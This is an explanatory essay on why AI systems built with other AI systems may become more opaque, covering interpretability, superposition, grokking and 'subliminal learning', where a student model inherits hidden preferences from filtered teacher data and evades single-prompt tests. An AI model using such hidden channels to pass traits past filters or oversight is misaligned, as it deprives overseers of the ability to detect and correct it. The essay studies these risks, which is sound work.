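# Black-box behaviour in AI systems built from other AI systems: why opacity may grow across generations and how it is measured

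## What makes an AI system a black box, and what makes its development recursive?

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe without being able to tell how one leads to the other. Large language models, the AI systems that write text and code and answer questions, are black boxes even though the companies that build them can read every number inside them. For the most part, the companies still cannot explain how those numbers produce a particular answer. Development is recursive because the companies use existing models to help build new ones. The older models write training text, score answers, write software and run experiments. Together, these facts suggest the hypothesis that opacity grows from one generation of models to the next. Testing it requires being clear about what there is to understand about a model and what one model can pass on to another.

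### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function made up of many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function that often works like a threshold. For example, a neuron with weights of 0.5 and −1 that receives 4 and 3 gets a sum of 2 − 3 = −1. If its function turns negative numbers into 0, the neuron outputs 0. This output is called an *activation*. The weights stay the same after training, while the activations change with the input. Neurons are arranged in *layers*, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input.

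*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes training as a search. The designers choose an architecture, meaning the number of neurons and their arrangement, which defines a family of possible networks that differ only in their weights. A loss function measures how far a network's predictions are from the correct ones. The learning algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, then changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss. People write the loss function and the learning algorithm, but not the weights.

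Suppose someone types this question into a language model: "Pens cost 3 euros each. Mara buys 4 and pays with a 20-euro note. How much change does she get?" A program first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, an architecture whose layers combine two operations. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so the activations at "change" can include information about the "3", the "4" and the "20". The other operation passes each position separately through ordinary neurons. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

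Training usually comes in stages. In *pretraining*, developers train the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The loss is high whenever the network gave the actual next token a low probability. After pretraining alone, a model might follow Mara's question with another question about shopping, because exercise sheets list one question after another. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, here perhaps a few thousand questions with good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers, a scorer rates them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For Mara's question, the scorer could be a one-line program that checks for an 8 at the end. *Distillation* trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. For example, a large model answers ten thousand change problems, and a small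 model trains on the answers.

Many models also write a *chain of thought*, which is intermediate reasoning that comes before the answer, such as "4 pens cost 12 euros, and 20 − 12 = 8." This text can help the model reach the answer, since every token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one. Once the model has written "12", later steps can use it. A model that answers "8" straight away has to do the whole calculation in its activations.

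### What opacity means

Philosophers of science discussed opacity in computer simulations well before language models existed. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys thought that most processes in computational science meet the stronger condition, because they are too fast and complex for a human to examine and justify every step. His definition is relative to a person and a time, so a process may be opaque to its users but not to its designer, or opaque now but not in ten years.

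Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objected that the definition leaves open which elements are relevant. If a simulation is divided into a few large steps, a scientist can know how each one came out, so the simulation is not opaque. If the steps are single additions, it is doubtful that every one matters. The same problem arises with a language model. Anyone with a calculator can check one multiplication inside it, but a person who had checked them all might still have no idea why Mara gets 8 euros. Beisbart proposed that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. He was writing only about simulations, but the proposal applies to AI with little change, and a claim that opacity *grows* needs a definition that allows for degrees. Opacity is therefore the degree to which people cannot tell how or why a system does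 what it does, and a black box is a highly opaque system.

People may be unable to understand a system for different reasons. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three. A company may keep its algorithm secret, readers may lack the technical education to follow code they can see, or the opacity may come from the scale and workings of machine learning itself. Neither disclosure nor education removes this third kind, which Burrell attributed to a mismatch between optimisation in a great many dimensions and the scale on which people reason. Similarly, according to Stein and Raidl, even designers with full access to the learning process may not understand how a network learns.

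Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets secrecy and illiteracy aside and asks what a skilled person with full access might still not know. Her answer has three levels:

- functional transparency, which is knowing what algorithm a program carries out;
- structural transparency, which is knowing how the code carries that algorithm out;
- run transparency, which is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data.

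Creel argues that a system can have any of these kinds of transparency without the others. For example, an observer who has a neural network's weights and an input can trace each neuron's response through the layers and predict the output, at least if the network is small. The observer may still not know what procedure the network has learned, or how much each neuron contributed to the result. Creel's examples for run transparency include the risk scores that courts use to predict reoffending. These scores can reproduce a racial skew in arrest records, and reading the algorithm will not reveal it, because the skew comes from how the data was produced.

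### Internals, reasoning and development

Creel's levels apply to programs in general, but a slightly different division is more useful for an AI model that other models may have helped build.

*Opacity of internals* is not knowing what a model's weights and activations compute. It is close to what Creel would call a lack of functional transparency. *Opacity of reasoning* is not being able to follow the steps a model took to reach a particular answer or action, so it concerns one case at a time. *Opacity of development* is not knowing how a model was built, from what, and why it was built that way. This category includes the skewed arrest records. It also includes a form of opacity that *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) finds in Humphreys's later writing on deep networks, which can lie in modelling work that the machine-learning system has taken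 over from people.

A single system's development, internals and reasoning can differ in how open they are. Suppose a university group trains a small model on change problems. Students write all the training texts, and the group publishes these with the code, the weights and a log of every decision and the reasons for it. The development is about as open as it can be, but the internals are still closed, because the weights are several million numbers and nobody has found how they carry out the subtraction. If the model answers Mara's question with only "8", its reasoning is closed too. If it first writes that 4 pens cost 12 euros, a reader can follow the steps, provided that the text matches what the network does, but the weights are no easier to understand.

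If a second group trains the same architecture on answers bought from a commercial model, the written reasoning may read exactly the same, but the group cannot say where its training material ultimately came from or why it has the quirks it has. Conversely, a ten-line program on an old disk with no notes has perfectly readable internals, but its history is lost.

### How one model enters the making of the next

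Recursive development means building a model with the outputs, judgements, code or research of earlier models. It is broader than *recursive self-improvement*, the idea that capable machines could help design still more capable successors, which goes back to I. J. Good's 1965 discussion of an "ultraintelligent machine". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a purely structural sense, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise points out that recursive self-improvement does not require one program to rewrite its own code. It does require the improvements from one cycle to add to the capacity for further improvement, and a growing share of AI in the work does not by itself show that this is happening. Recursive development does not have this requirement, so it includes cases where a successor is worse than the model that helped make it.

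An earlier model can enter the process in four ways, and the most direct is through *training data*. Distillation is the clearest example. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, describes another, STaR, in which a model improves by training on its own reasoning that led to correct answers. With Mara's question, the model might write fifty solutions, a filter would keep the ones that end in 8, and the next round of training would use those. The filter checks only the answer, so a solution with two errors that happen to cancel also passes.

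Models also grade answers, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer and people are slow and expensive scorers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines an "evaluator" as anything that turns a candidate output into a signal of quality. It calls evaluators with a guarantee of soundness, such as formal proof checkers, "verifiers" and the rest "judges". A model that rates how clearly an answer explains the sum to Mara is a judge. Self-Rewarding Language Models, a method *CARE* also covers, uses a model's own judgements to improve both the model and the reward model that scores it. *CARE* warns that a generator and an evaluator with the same biases can reinforce existing errors. Through grading, the successor inherits a standard for what counts as a good answer, which nobody may have written down.

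Models also shape their successors by writing *code* that prepares the data, runs the training and tests the result. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects the companies' own reports that AI writes three quarters or more of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This code can affect the successor without becoming part of it. If a data-cleaning script dropped every problem in which the change comes to zero, the finished model would be weaker at such problems, and no one could trace the weakness to the script by examining the model's weights.

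Finally, a model can propose the *design*, meaning which experiment to run, which training recipe to try, or what to change in the architecture. Chen and colleagues mention FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems that discover algorithms that feed back into the infrastructure of AI development. They also borrow a scale from the AI company Anthropic. It starts with people writing all the code and moves through chatbots that help with coding, agents that code on their own, and agents that delegate work to other agents. It ends with agents that design and train their successors. According to Anthropic, current systems are far along this scale in carrying out work, but choosing which problems matter is still a bottleneck.

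Human involvement varies within each of the four routes. Chen and colleagues distinguish a human *in* the loop, who reviews each change, from a human *on* the loop, who lets an automatic signal drive the improvement and audits the outcome. A closed loop has no human review. The agents in *CARE* have a human on the loop. Reviewing past work, tracing errors and training are automatic, but a new version must pass an evaluation before it goes into production. Nearly all the papers in the survey describe similar arrangements. This is limited evidence about the leading laboratories because, as the survey notes, outsiders know only what those laboratories choose to publish.

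### Generations and product releases

A *generation* is one step in a lineage, from a model to a successor that it helped to produce. Generations need not match version numbers or release dates. A company could release a fifth version that the fourth did not help to produce. It could also train a small model on its flagship's answers and release both on the same day, even though the small model is one generation later. A method like STaR can produce several generations within a single product. Laboratories also use models internally before releasing them, as Bodkin and colleagues note of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so a model may help to build a successor before it has a release date.

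A new model is also often built with the help of several others. The data may come from one model, the grades from a second and the code from a third that belongs to a competitor. A lineage is therefore more like a family tree than a list of versions. Successive releases usually differ in size, data and training method all at once, so a trend across releases cannot by itself show the effect of using one model to help make the next.

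### The argument that opacity compounds

Climate models have become harder to understand as they have grown. Creel, following the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, describes how modellers keep adding components for oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation, and make them work together with kludges, which are local fixes with no basis in theory. As these fixes accumulate, the whole model becomes hard to understand, even though competent people wrote it. The argument about AI is similar and rests on three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

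**Successors inherit internal parts that nobody has understood.** A student model that reproduces its teacher's outputs may pick up habits that no one had identified in the teacher. If a judge's scores depend on some unknown property of the answers, training a successor to score well will favour that property. Opacity compounds only if the student is harder to understand than it would have been without the teacher. A student that inherits unknown habits might still be exactly as opaque as its teacher, or as any network of its size trained on human writing.

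**People know less about how each successor was made.** Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before any of it becomes too difficult for an expert to understand. Each script and experiment could be comprehensible, but nobody would have read it. The effect would build up if people relied on a model whose development they had lost track of to build and explain the next one.

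**More capable models show less of their reasoning.** A stronger model may do more of the work in its activations before it has to write anything, so that it answers Mara's question, and much harder ones, without writing down the 12. Or it may write just as much as before, but the text may track the underlying computation less closely. Unlike the claims about internals and development, this one ties opacity to capability alone, so it could hold for a series of models that were not used to build one another. It bears on recursive development only to the extent that using models to build models makes them more capable.

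## Why can a deep network not be read from its weights?

A network trained only on human-written text, with no earlier model involved, is already a black box. Any opacity that recursive development adds comes on top of this. The finished weights are hard to interpret because layers build on one another and single neurons take part in several unrelated computations. Even with a complete record of the training, people may also be unable to say why it produced these weights rather than others.

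### Layers that fold their input

The *ReLU*, or rectified linear unit, is a common threshold function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a function of this kind between layers, the neurons would only multiply and add, so a hundred layers could compute no more than a single layer could, and one table of weights would describe the whole network.

Two neurons are enough to show the effect. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, combined them into a function now usually called the tent map. For an x between 0 and 1, it is

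t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2).

The second neuron outputs 0 up to x = 1/2, so t(x) = 2x. Beyond that point the second neuron switches on, and t(x) = 2 − 2x. The graph is a tent that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so 0.3 and 0.7 both give 0.6. Since the output also lies between 0 and 1, another layer of two neurons can apply t to it. The graph then has two tents, made of four straight pieces, and every further layer doubles the number of pieces. Ten layers of two neurons each give 2^10 = 1,024 pieces.

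A single layer would need far more neurons to do this. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) gives a formula for the maximum number of pieces a single layer can make. With one input, the maximum is the number of neurons plus one, so 20 neurons make at most 21 pieces, and 1,024 pieces would take 1,023 neurons. Stacking layers multiplies the number of pieces, while widening a layer only adds to it. The paper compares each layer to a fold because the layer maps different inputs to the same output. Whatever later layers do then applies to all of those inputs at once, as a single cut through folded paper leaves many holes.

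Folding makes it hard to interpret a weight on its own. Suppose we replace the 2 and −4 in every layer with 0.8 and −1.6. Each layer still computes a tent, but its peak is now 0.4, which is too low to switch on the second neuron of the next layer. Ten layers then produce a single tent with two pieces and a height of about 0.05. So one cannot tell from the shape of one layer's graph whether the whole network has 1,024 pieces or two. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) uses this kind of rescaling to argue that the famous advantage of depth disappears if one measures a network by the size of its weights instead of the number of its neurons.

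However, the 1,024-piece function is not hard to understand, because a one-line formula can replace the whole list of pieces. Telgarsky derived a formula for any number of layers. For ten layers, the output is twice the distance from 512x to the nearest whole number. When x = 0.3, 512x is 153.6, which is 0.4 away from 154, so the output is 0.8. Applying t ten times gives the same answer.

The number of pieces measures a network's flexibility, meaning how complicated a function it can represent, rather than its opacity. Montúfar and colleagues proposed the count for this purpose, and it became a standard measure. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) points out that researchers do not all count in the same way. A single layer of 1,023 neurons whose graph bends at random places by random amounts has exactly as many pieces as the ten-layer network,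 but there may be no description of it much shorter than a full list of its pieces.

Trained networks also have far fewer pieces than the maximum. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) shows that, at the start of training, the average number of pieces along a straight line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. In the experiments, this number stayed roughly constant during training. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) describes an attempt to increase the number. A network with 96 neurons learned to classify handwritten digits, some with corrupted labels that it could only memorise. The count stayed close to 96 and rose only slightly when there was more to memorise. A network with few pieces can still be a black box, because people lack a short description of it in terms they know, and the number of pieces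 does not determine whether one exists.

### Features, circuits and crowded neurons

To describe a network briefly, people need to identify its parts. *Mechanistic interpretability*, the study of the internal mechanisms of neural networks, works mainly with two kinds of part. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is about money". A *circuit* is a part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation, usually by combining some features into others. The research programme that made circuits prominent treats a network as a set of interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). In the tent network the parts are easy to see, because each pair of neurons is a circuit that computes one tent.

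Features are hard to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) did not want to limit the term to properties that people understand, because a network that predicts protein shapes might rely on a chemical structure for which nobody has a concept yet. They settled on defining a feature as a property that would reliably get its own neuron in a sufficiently large network, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

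They also assumed that networks represent features as directions. The activations of a layer with two neurons are two numbers, which you can draw as an arrow on paper. With 1,000 neurons, the arrow lies in a 1,000-dimensional space. A feature is then a direction in that space, and the further the arrow extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen".

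Some neurons in the image network InceptionV1 respond to curves and little else. Networks would be simpler to read if each feature's direction belonged to exactly one neuron in this way, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models. Many neurons there are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap.

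Elhage and colleagues tested whether this can happen at all in networks small enough to draw. In the simplest case the input is a list x of five numbers, one for each feature. Each number is 0 with a probability S, the *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the five numbers into two and then recover them:

h = Wx, and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

W is a table of weights that assigns each feature an arrow in the plane. Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and it reads each feature back by measuring how far h extends along that feature's arrow. The list b holds adjustable constants called *biases*. The loss is the squared error between x and x′, with each feature's error weighted by the importance the experimenters assigned it.

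The number of features the network kept depended on their sparsity, meaning how often they were 0. When the features were rarely 0, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular arrows and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90% it kept all five, with their arrows in a regular pentagon.

In a pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72° apart and all other pairs are 144° apart. If the arrows have length 1, the overlap between two of them is the cosine of the angle between them, which is cos 72° ≈ 0.31 for neighbours and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 for the rest. The table gives the values the network recovers when a feature is fully on, ignoring the biases.

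| Input | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1 is on, before the ReLU | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Only 1 is on, after the ReLU | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 are on, before the ReLU | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 are on, after the ReLU | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is on, the ReLU sets the large negative errors to zero, and a slightly negative bias can reduce the remaining errors of 0.31. When features 1 and 3 are on together, the result is badly wrong because the strongest reading is for feature 2, which is absent. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only if features are rarely on together. Two or more of the five are on together in about 8% of inputs if each is on a tenth of the time, and in about 81% if each is on half the time.

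Elhage and colleagues describe this as a balance between the benefit of storing another feature and the interference it causes. In a network without the ReLU, negative overlaps cause as much interference as positive ones, and storing more features than there are dimensions is never worthwhile. The ReLU removes the interference from negative overlaps as long as only one feature is on. A space of n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, so larger spaces have far more room than a plane. Language seems well suited to this kind of storage, since a given feature, such as one for 20-euro notes, is irrelevant to most sentences.

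The pentagon also shows why single neurons become hard to read. Suppose the two numbers in h are the activations of two neurons, and feature 1 points along the first neuron's axis. Feature 3 at full strength then sets the second neuron to 0.59, and so does feature 2 at a strength of 0.62. Someone who watches only the second neuron cannot tell these cases apart. The two neurons together still distinguish them, but a person has to know the features' directions to tell which feature is active, and training leaves no record of those directions.

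### Does superposition occur in large models?

Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition is possible, but they said it was very unclear what carries over from toy models to real networks. Later work has not removed the doubt. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, credits the toy models with showing that superposition occurs in at least some situations. Barez and colleagues still list superposition as a hypothesis.

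Polysemantic neurons are not conclusive evidence of superposition, because they can have other causes. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic by accident, through noise or a training rule that favours few active neurons. Some of the apparent mixing may also come from how researchers measure it. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines neurons that respond to "bank" as both a financial institution and the side of a river. Standard metrics count these as superposition, but most of the shared neurons responded to the word form, whatever its meaning, and only a small remainder looked like separate concepts packed together.

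The toy analysis also covers just one step of compression and recovery. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the analysis does not describe how a deep model's output depends on its input across all the layers.

A neuron in a language model that has several meanings is hard to read whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If neurons share meanings because the network has more features than neurons, a wider network should need less sharing. It also makes sense to search for the directions in the network's activations that represent individual features. Sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that try to separate overlapping features, are designed for this. If the mixing is accidental, it could persist even in a network with neurons to spare.

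### Why training ended with these weights

Even a full list of a model's features and circuits would not explain why training produced them. Stein and Raidl call this gap *learning opacity* and define it as a lack of understanding of how the weights develop during training and what phenomena appear along the way. It is a form of opacity of development, and keeping records does not remove it. Even with its complete log, the university group might not know why its model learned subtraction one way rather than another.

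Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to three properties that training shares with complex natural systems: sensitivity to initial conditions, feedback and sensitivity to context. Their evidence is stronger for some of these properties than for others.

**Sensitivity to initial conditions** means that small differences at the start can grow into large ones. In the tent map, each pass doubles a small gap between two inputs until they land on opposite sides of the fold. Stein and Raidl use a rounded version, the logistic map 4x(1 − x), in which starting points of 0.51 and 0.52 lead after ten steps to about 0.53 and 0.996. Their evidence from network training concerns the recipe for drawing the random initial weights more than the exact values drawn. In one image-classification experiment, a network learned with one recipe but failed to converge with another that differed in a single parameter.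 In a different experiment, the choice of recipe changed the test error by up to 12%.

The comparison with nature is only partly accurate. AI developers know every initial weight, whereas meteorologists can never measure the atmosphere's state exactly. Developers can also repeat a run, with small differences caused by hardware and rounding. But they usually cannot predict what a recipe will produce without trying it, so Stein and Raidl describe the loss as one of practical understanding.

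**Feedback** is part of gradient descent by definition. In each step, the algorithm updates a weight according to

new weight = old weight − ε × gradient,

where the gradient measures how the loss would change if that weight changed, and ε sets the size of the step. The gradient depends on all the other weights, and changing this weight alters the gradients for all of them at the next step. Stein and Raidl compare this to predators and prey, whose numbers keep changing each other's prospects. They suggest that feedback is one reason why researchers have no manageable theory of how the weights of realistic networks evolve. Researchers have to run experiments and generalise from them, with all the usual risks of biased designs and results that others cannot reproduce.

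Feedback between parameters during training is not enough to make a model opaque. When gradient descent fits a straight line to a set of points, the slope and the intercept influence each other's updates, but a textbook formula still gives the answer in advance. Opacity arises when the feedback runs through the stacked, non-linear layers of a deep network.

**Sensitivity to context** means that what a network learns depends on its training data, including the order of that data. In one experiment, a network was trained on images of squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then on a more varied set of shapes. Its performance on new images depended on when the switch came. Any network must respond to its data to learn, so the opacity comes from effects that no one could foresee by looking at the data. In one case that Stein and Raidl cite, an invisible change to one training image flipped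 the predictions for 16 of 30 test images. They leave open whether this sensitivity also prevents general explanations of learning, because they know of no study that has tested whether such explanations still hold when the data changes.

Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible, because removing them would change how networks learn. The argument is strongest for the fine detail of individual weights. Their examples come mostly from image classifiers, and they suggest that a coarser description could make training easier to analyse. At least one small network has such a description, for both its weights and its training.

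### A small network that people have read

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a single-layer transformer on *modular addition*. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and has to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For 55 and 71, the sum is 126, so the answer is 13. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs (113 × 113) without being told the rule.

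The authors worked out that the network turns numbers into rotations. With the simplest possible wave, 55 is 55/113 of a full turn and 71 is 71/113. Together they make one full turn and 13/113 of another, which is the same position on the circle as 13. The network performs this calculation in three steps:

1. It represents each input a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k sets the frequency.
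2. It combines the values for a and b into those for their sum, through identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

One slow wave would separate neighbouring answers poorly. With k = 1, the correct answer, 13, would score 1 and the wrong answer 14 would score 0.998. The network instead adds waves at five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, answer 13 would score 5 and answer 14 about −2.

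A plausible explanation of a network can be wrong, so testing it matters as much as finding it. The activations rose and fell in regular waves throughout the network. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, accounted for almost everything in the weights between the neurons and the outputs. Deleting any one of these frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply. Deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest had been noise. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activations made the network perform worse than uniform guessing. These tests are stronger evidence than a resemblance between the weights and a formula, because they show that the network depends on the parts identified in the explanation.

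The same analysis made the training less opaque. The network soon answered every training question correctly but kept failing on new ones until, after about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on them jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the five frequencies worked on their own at each stage and found that the circuit formed gradually before the jump. The network memorised answers for about 1,400 passes, then built the circuit until about pass 9,400. The memorised answers faded and accuracy on new questions rose only after that. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, because the circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar rule did not grok.

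Some learning opacity remains even here. The researchers could not predict when a jump would occur. Other researchers later found that transformers learn modular addition with one of two algorithms, nicknamed "Clock" and "Pizza". According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), people cannot yet explain the training that produces these algorithms as well as they can explain the algorithms themselves.

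The method has not carried over to large models. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work for one task that a single circuit solves, and larger models combine many bigger circuits. The small network was also unusually tidy, with 433 of its 512 neurons each closely following a single frequency, so the researchers could sort most of them into groups by hand. This would not work with polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. They could also test the network on every possible question, whereas a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^47 possible prompts of just ten tokens, far too many to test.

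Newer methods automate part of the search for circuits in large models, but someone still has to recognise what a circuit computes. In this case, a member of the team noticed periodic patterns inside the network, which suggested Fourier analysis, the mathematics of waves. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that this approach is specific to modular addition. People do not know beforehand which mathematics to look for in most of what a language model does, such as choosing a polite phrase or working out Mara's change.

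## Does training on another model's outputs make the new model harder to understand?

There is good evidence that a model trained on another model's outputs inherits hidden behaviours from it, but much less evidence that this makes it harder to understand than a similar network trained on human text.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a student model can pick up a preference from data with no visible connection to it. The researchers told a teacher language model to love owls, using a *system prompt*, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. The teacher then continued lists of arbitrary numbers, and a filter discarded every reply that contained anything else. The researchers trained the student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining numbers. When asked for its favourite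 animal, the student named the owl more often than it had before training.

The shift can be large. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports one replication in which the share of answers naming the wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. The effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or chains of thought instead of numbers.

A preference usually passes from teacher to student only if both start from the same model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that the love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a model from the Qwen family. The numbers therefore seem to contain no message about owls that any reader could decode. However, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports weak transfer between different base models. In a related effect called phantom transfer, the teacher answers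 ordinary questions and the preference crosses between models more easily. People and AI judges can often find faint traces of the preference in those answers, though.

### Why copying one output can change another

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the role of the shared start. Suppose the teacher and student both begin with weights θ₀, and training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the table that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs now differ from the original ones by about JΔ, and the student tries to close this gap. With a squared-error loss, one step of gradient descent with step size η moves the student's weights by

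δ = η JᵀJΔ,

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To compare the two movements, multiply them weight by weight and add up the products:

Δ · δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction, whatever inputs it trains on. If the step Δ lowered some loss, such as one that is low for a model that loves owls, a small enough step by the student will also lower that loss or, at worst, leave it roughly unchanged. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives a similar result for a single training input. The shared start matters because it gives both networks the same J.

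A hypothetical network has only two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Its preference for owls is a, and the number it outputs is a + b. The teacher is a copy of this network in which training has raised a to 1, so it outputs 1. The student is another copy, still at 0, that is trained only to match this number. Since both weights affect the number equally, gradient descent raises them together and stops when each is 0.5. The student then has half of the teacher's preference, although none of its training examples concerned owls. If the student were a different kind of network, raising a might increase the number but reduce the preference, and copying the teacher would then have the opposite effect.

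The theorem is narrower than the experiments. It covers one small training step, while real training takes many. It also assumes that the student's outputs can be compared with the teacher's full outputs, but most students are trained only on the tokens the teacher sampled. It establishes the direction of the effect but not its size, which could be too small to notice. In the owl experiment, the teacher's preference also came from an instruction, so its weights never changed.

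The effect survives many training steps, at least in small networks. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained an ordinary network, the teacher, to recognise handwritten digits. A student with the same random initial weights was given only noise as input and trained to copy six extra teacher outputs that did not stand for any digit. It still learned to recognise digits nearly as well as the teacher. Its performance fell when the teacher had moved far from its initial weights, as expected of a result that holds only near them.

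Zhang and Chen then took a teacher that classified both digits and clothing and trained it to confuse trousers with sandals. The student copied only the teacher's answers about digits. A narrow network passed on about 41% of the confusion, while two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, passed on practically none. How much a student inherits therefore depends on how strongly the copied outputs and the hidden trait rely on the same weights. Neither a filter nor a human reader can judge that overlap from the training data alone.

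### The dispute over LoRA

Most of these experiments with language models did not update every weight. They used *LoRA*, or low-rank adaptation, a cheap method of fine-tuning that freezes each table of weights W₀ and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA.

B is a tall, narrow table with r columns, A is a short, wide table with r rows, and α sets the strength of the correction. The number r is the *rank*. For a 1,000-by-1,000 table, full fine-tuning adjusts a million weights, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 16,000 and can change the layer's output in only eight independent directions.

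Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is a side effect of this restriction. With 10,000 number sequences per student, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. It weakened at lower and higher ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. If this explanation were complete, developers could avoid the problem by updating all the weights.

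Feng and colleagues traced the pattern to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate at every rank, but low ranks need a larger one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student did so only 3% of the time. But with 500,000 different sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

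The extra data had to be new. After 40 passes over the same 10,000 sequences, high-rank students still showed less of the preference than students that had gone through 25,800 sequences twice. Feng and colleagues suggest that a flexible student can memorise a small dataset, but that as the dataset grows, it becomes easier to imitate the teacher that produced the numbers, including its bias. They report each setting at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so their results indicate how much can pass from teacher to student, not how much usually does.

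Later replications also count against the idea that LoRA is the cause. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) looked for inherited traits in images and found a shift in the expected direction in 9 of 12 students at rank 64 and 10 of 12 at rank 256. Students trained with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA also generated cats more often than the original model. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes tests of five traits at ranks 128 and 256, in which the target preference rose more when LoRA changed only the early layers.

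Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends heavily on context. The student that named the wolf in 50.4% of answers did so under the system prompt it had trained with. Without that prompt, it named the wolf in 12.9%. The wording of the test matters too. Many of Feng and colleagues' students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions. A company that tested its student under only one prompt, or with only one kind of question, could easily miss an inherited trait.

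### Finding the inherited trait inside the student

Subliminal learning makes development more opaque, because someone could read every training example and still not know what the student model had learned from them. But the student's internals are not necessarily harder to read. In the simplest cases, researchers have found the inherited trait there quite easily.

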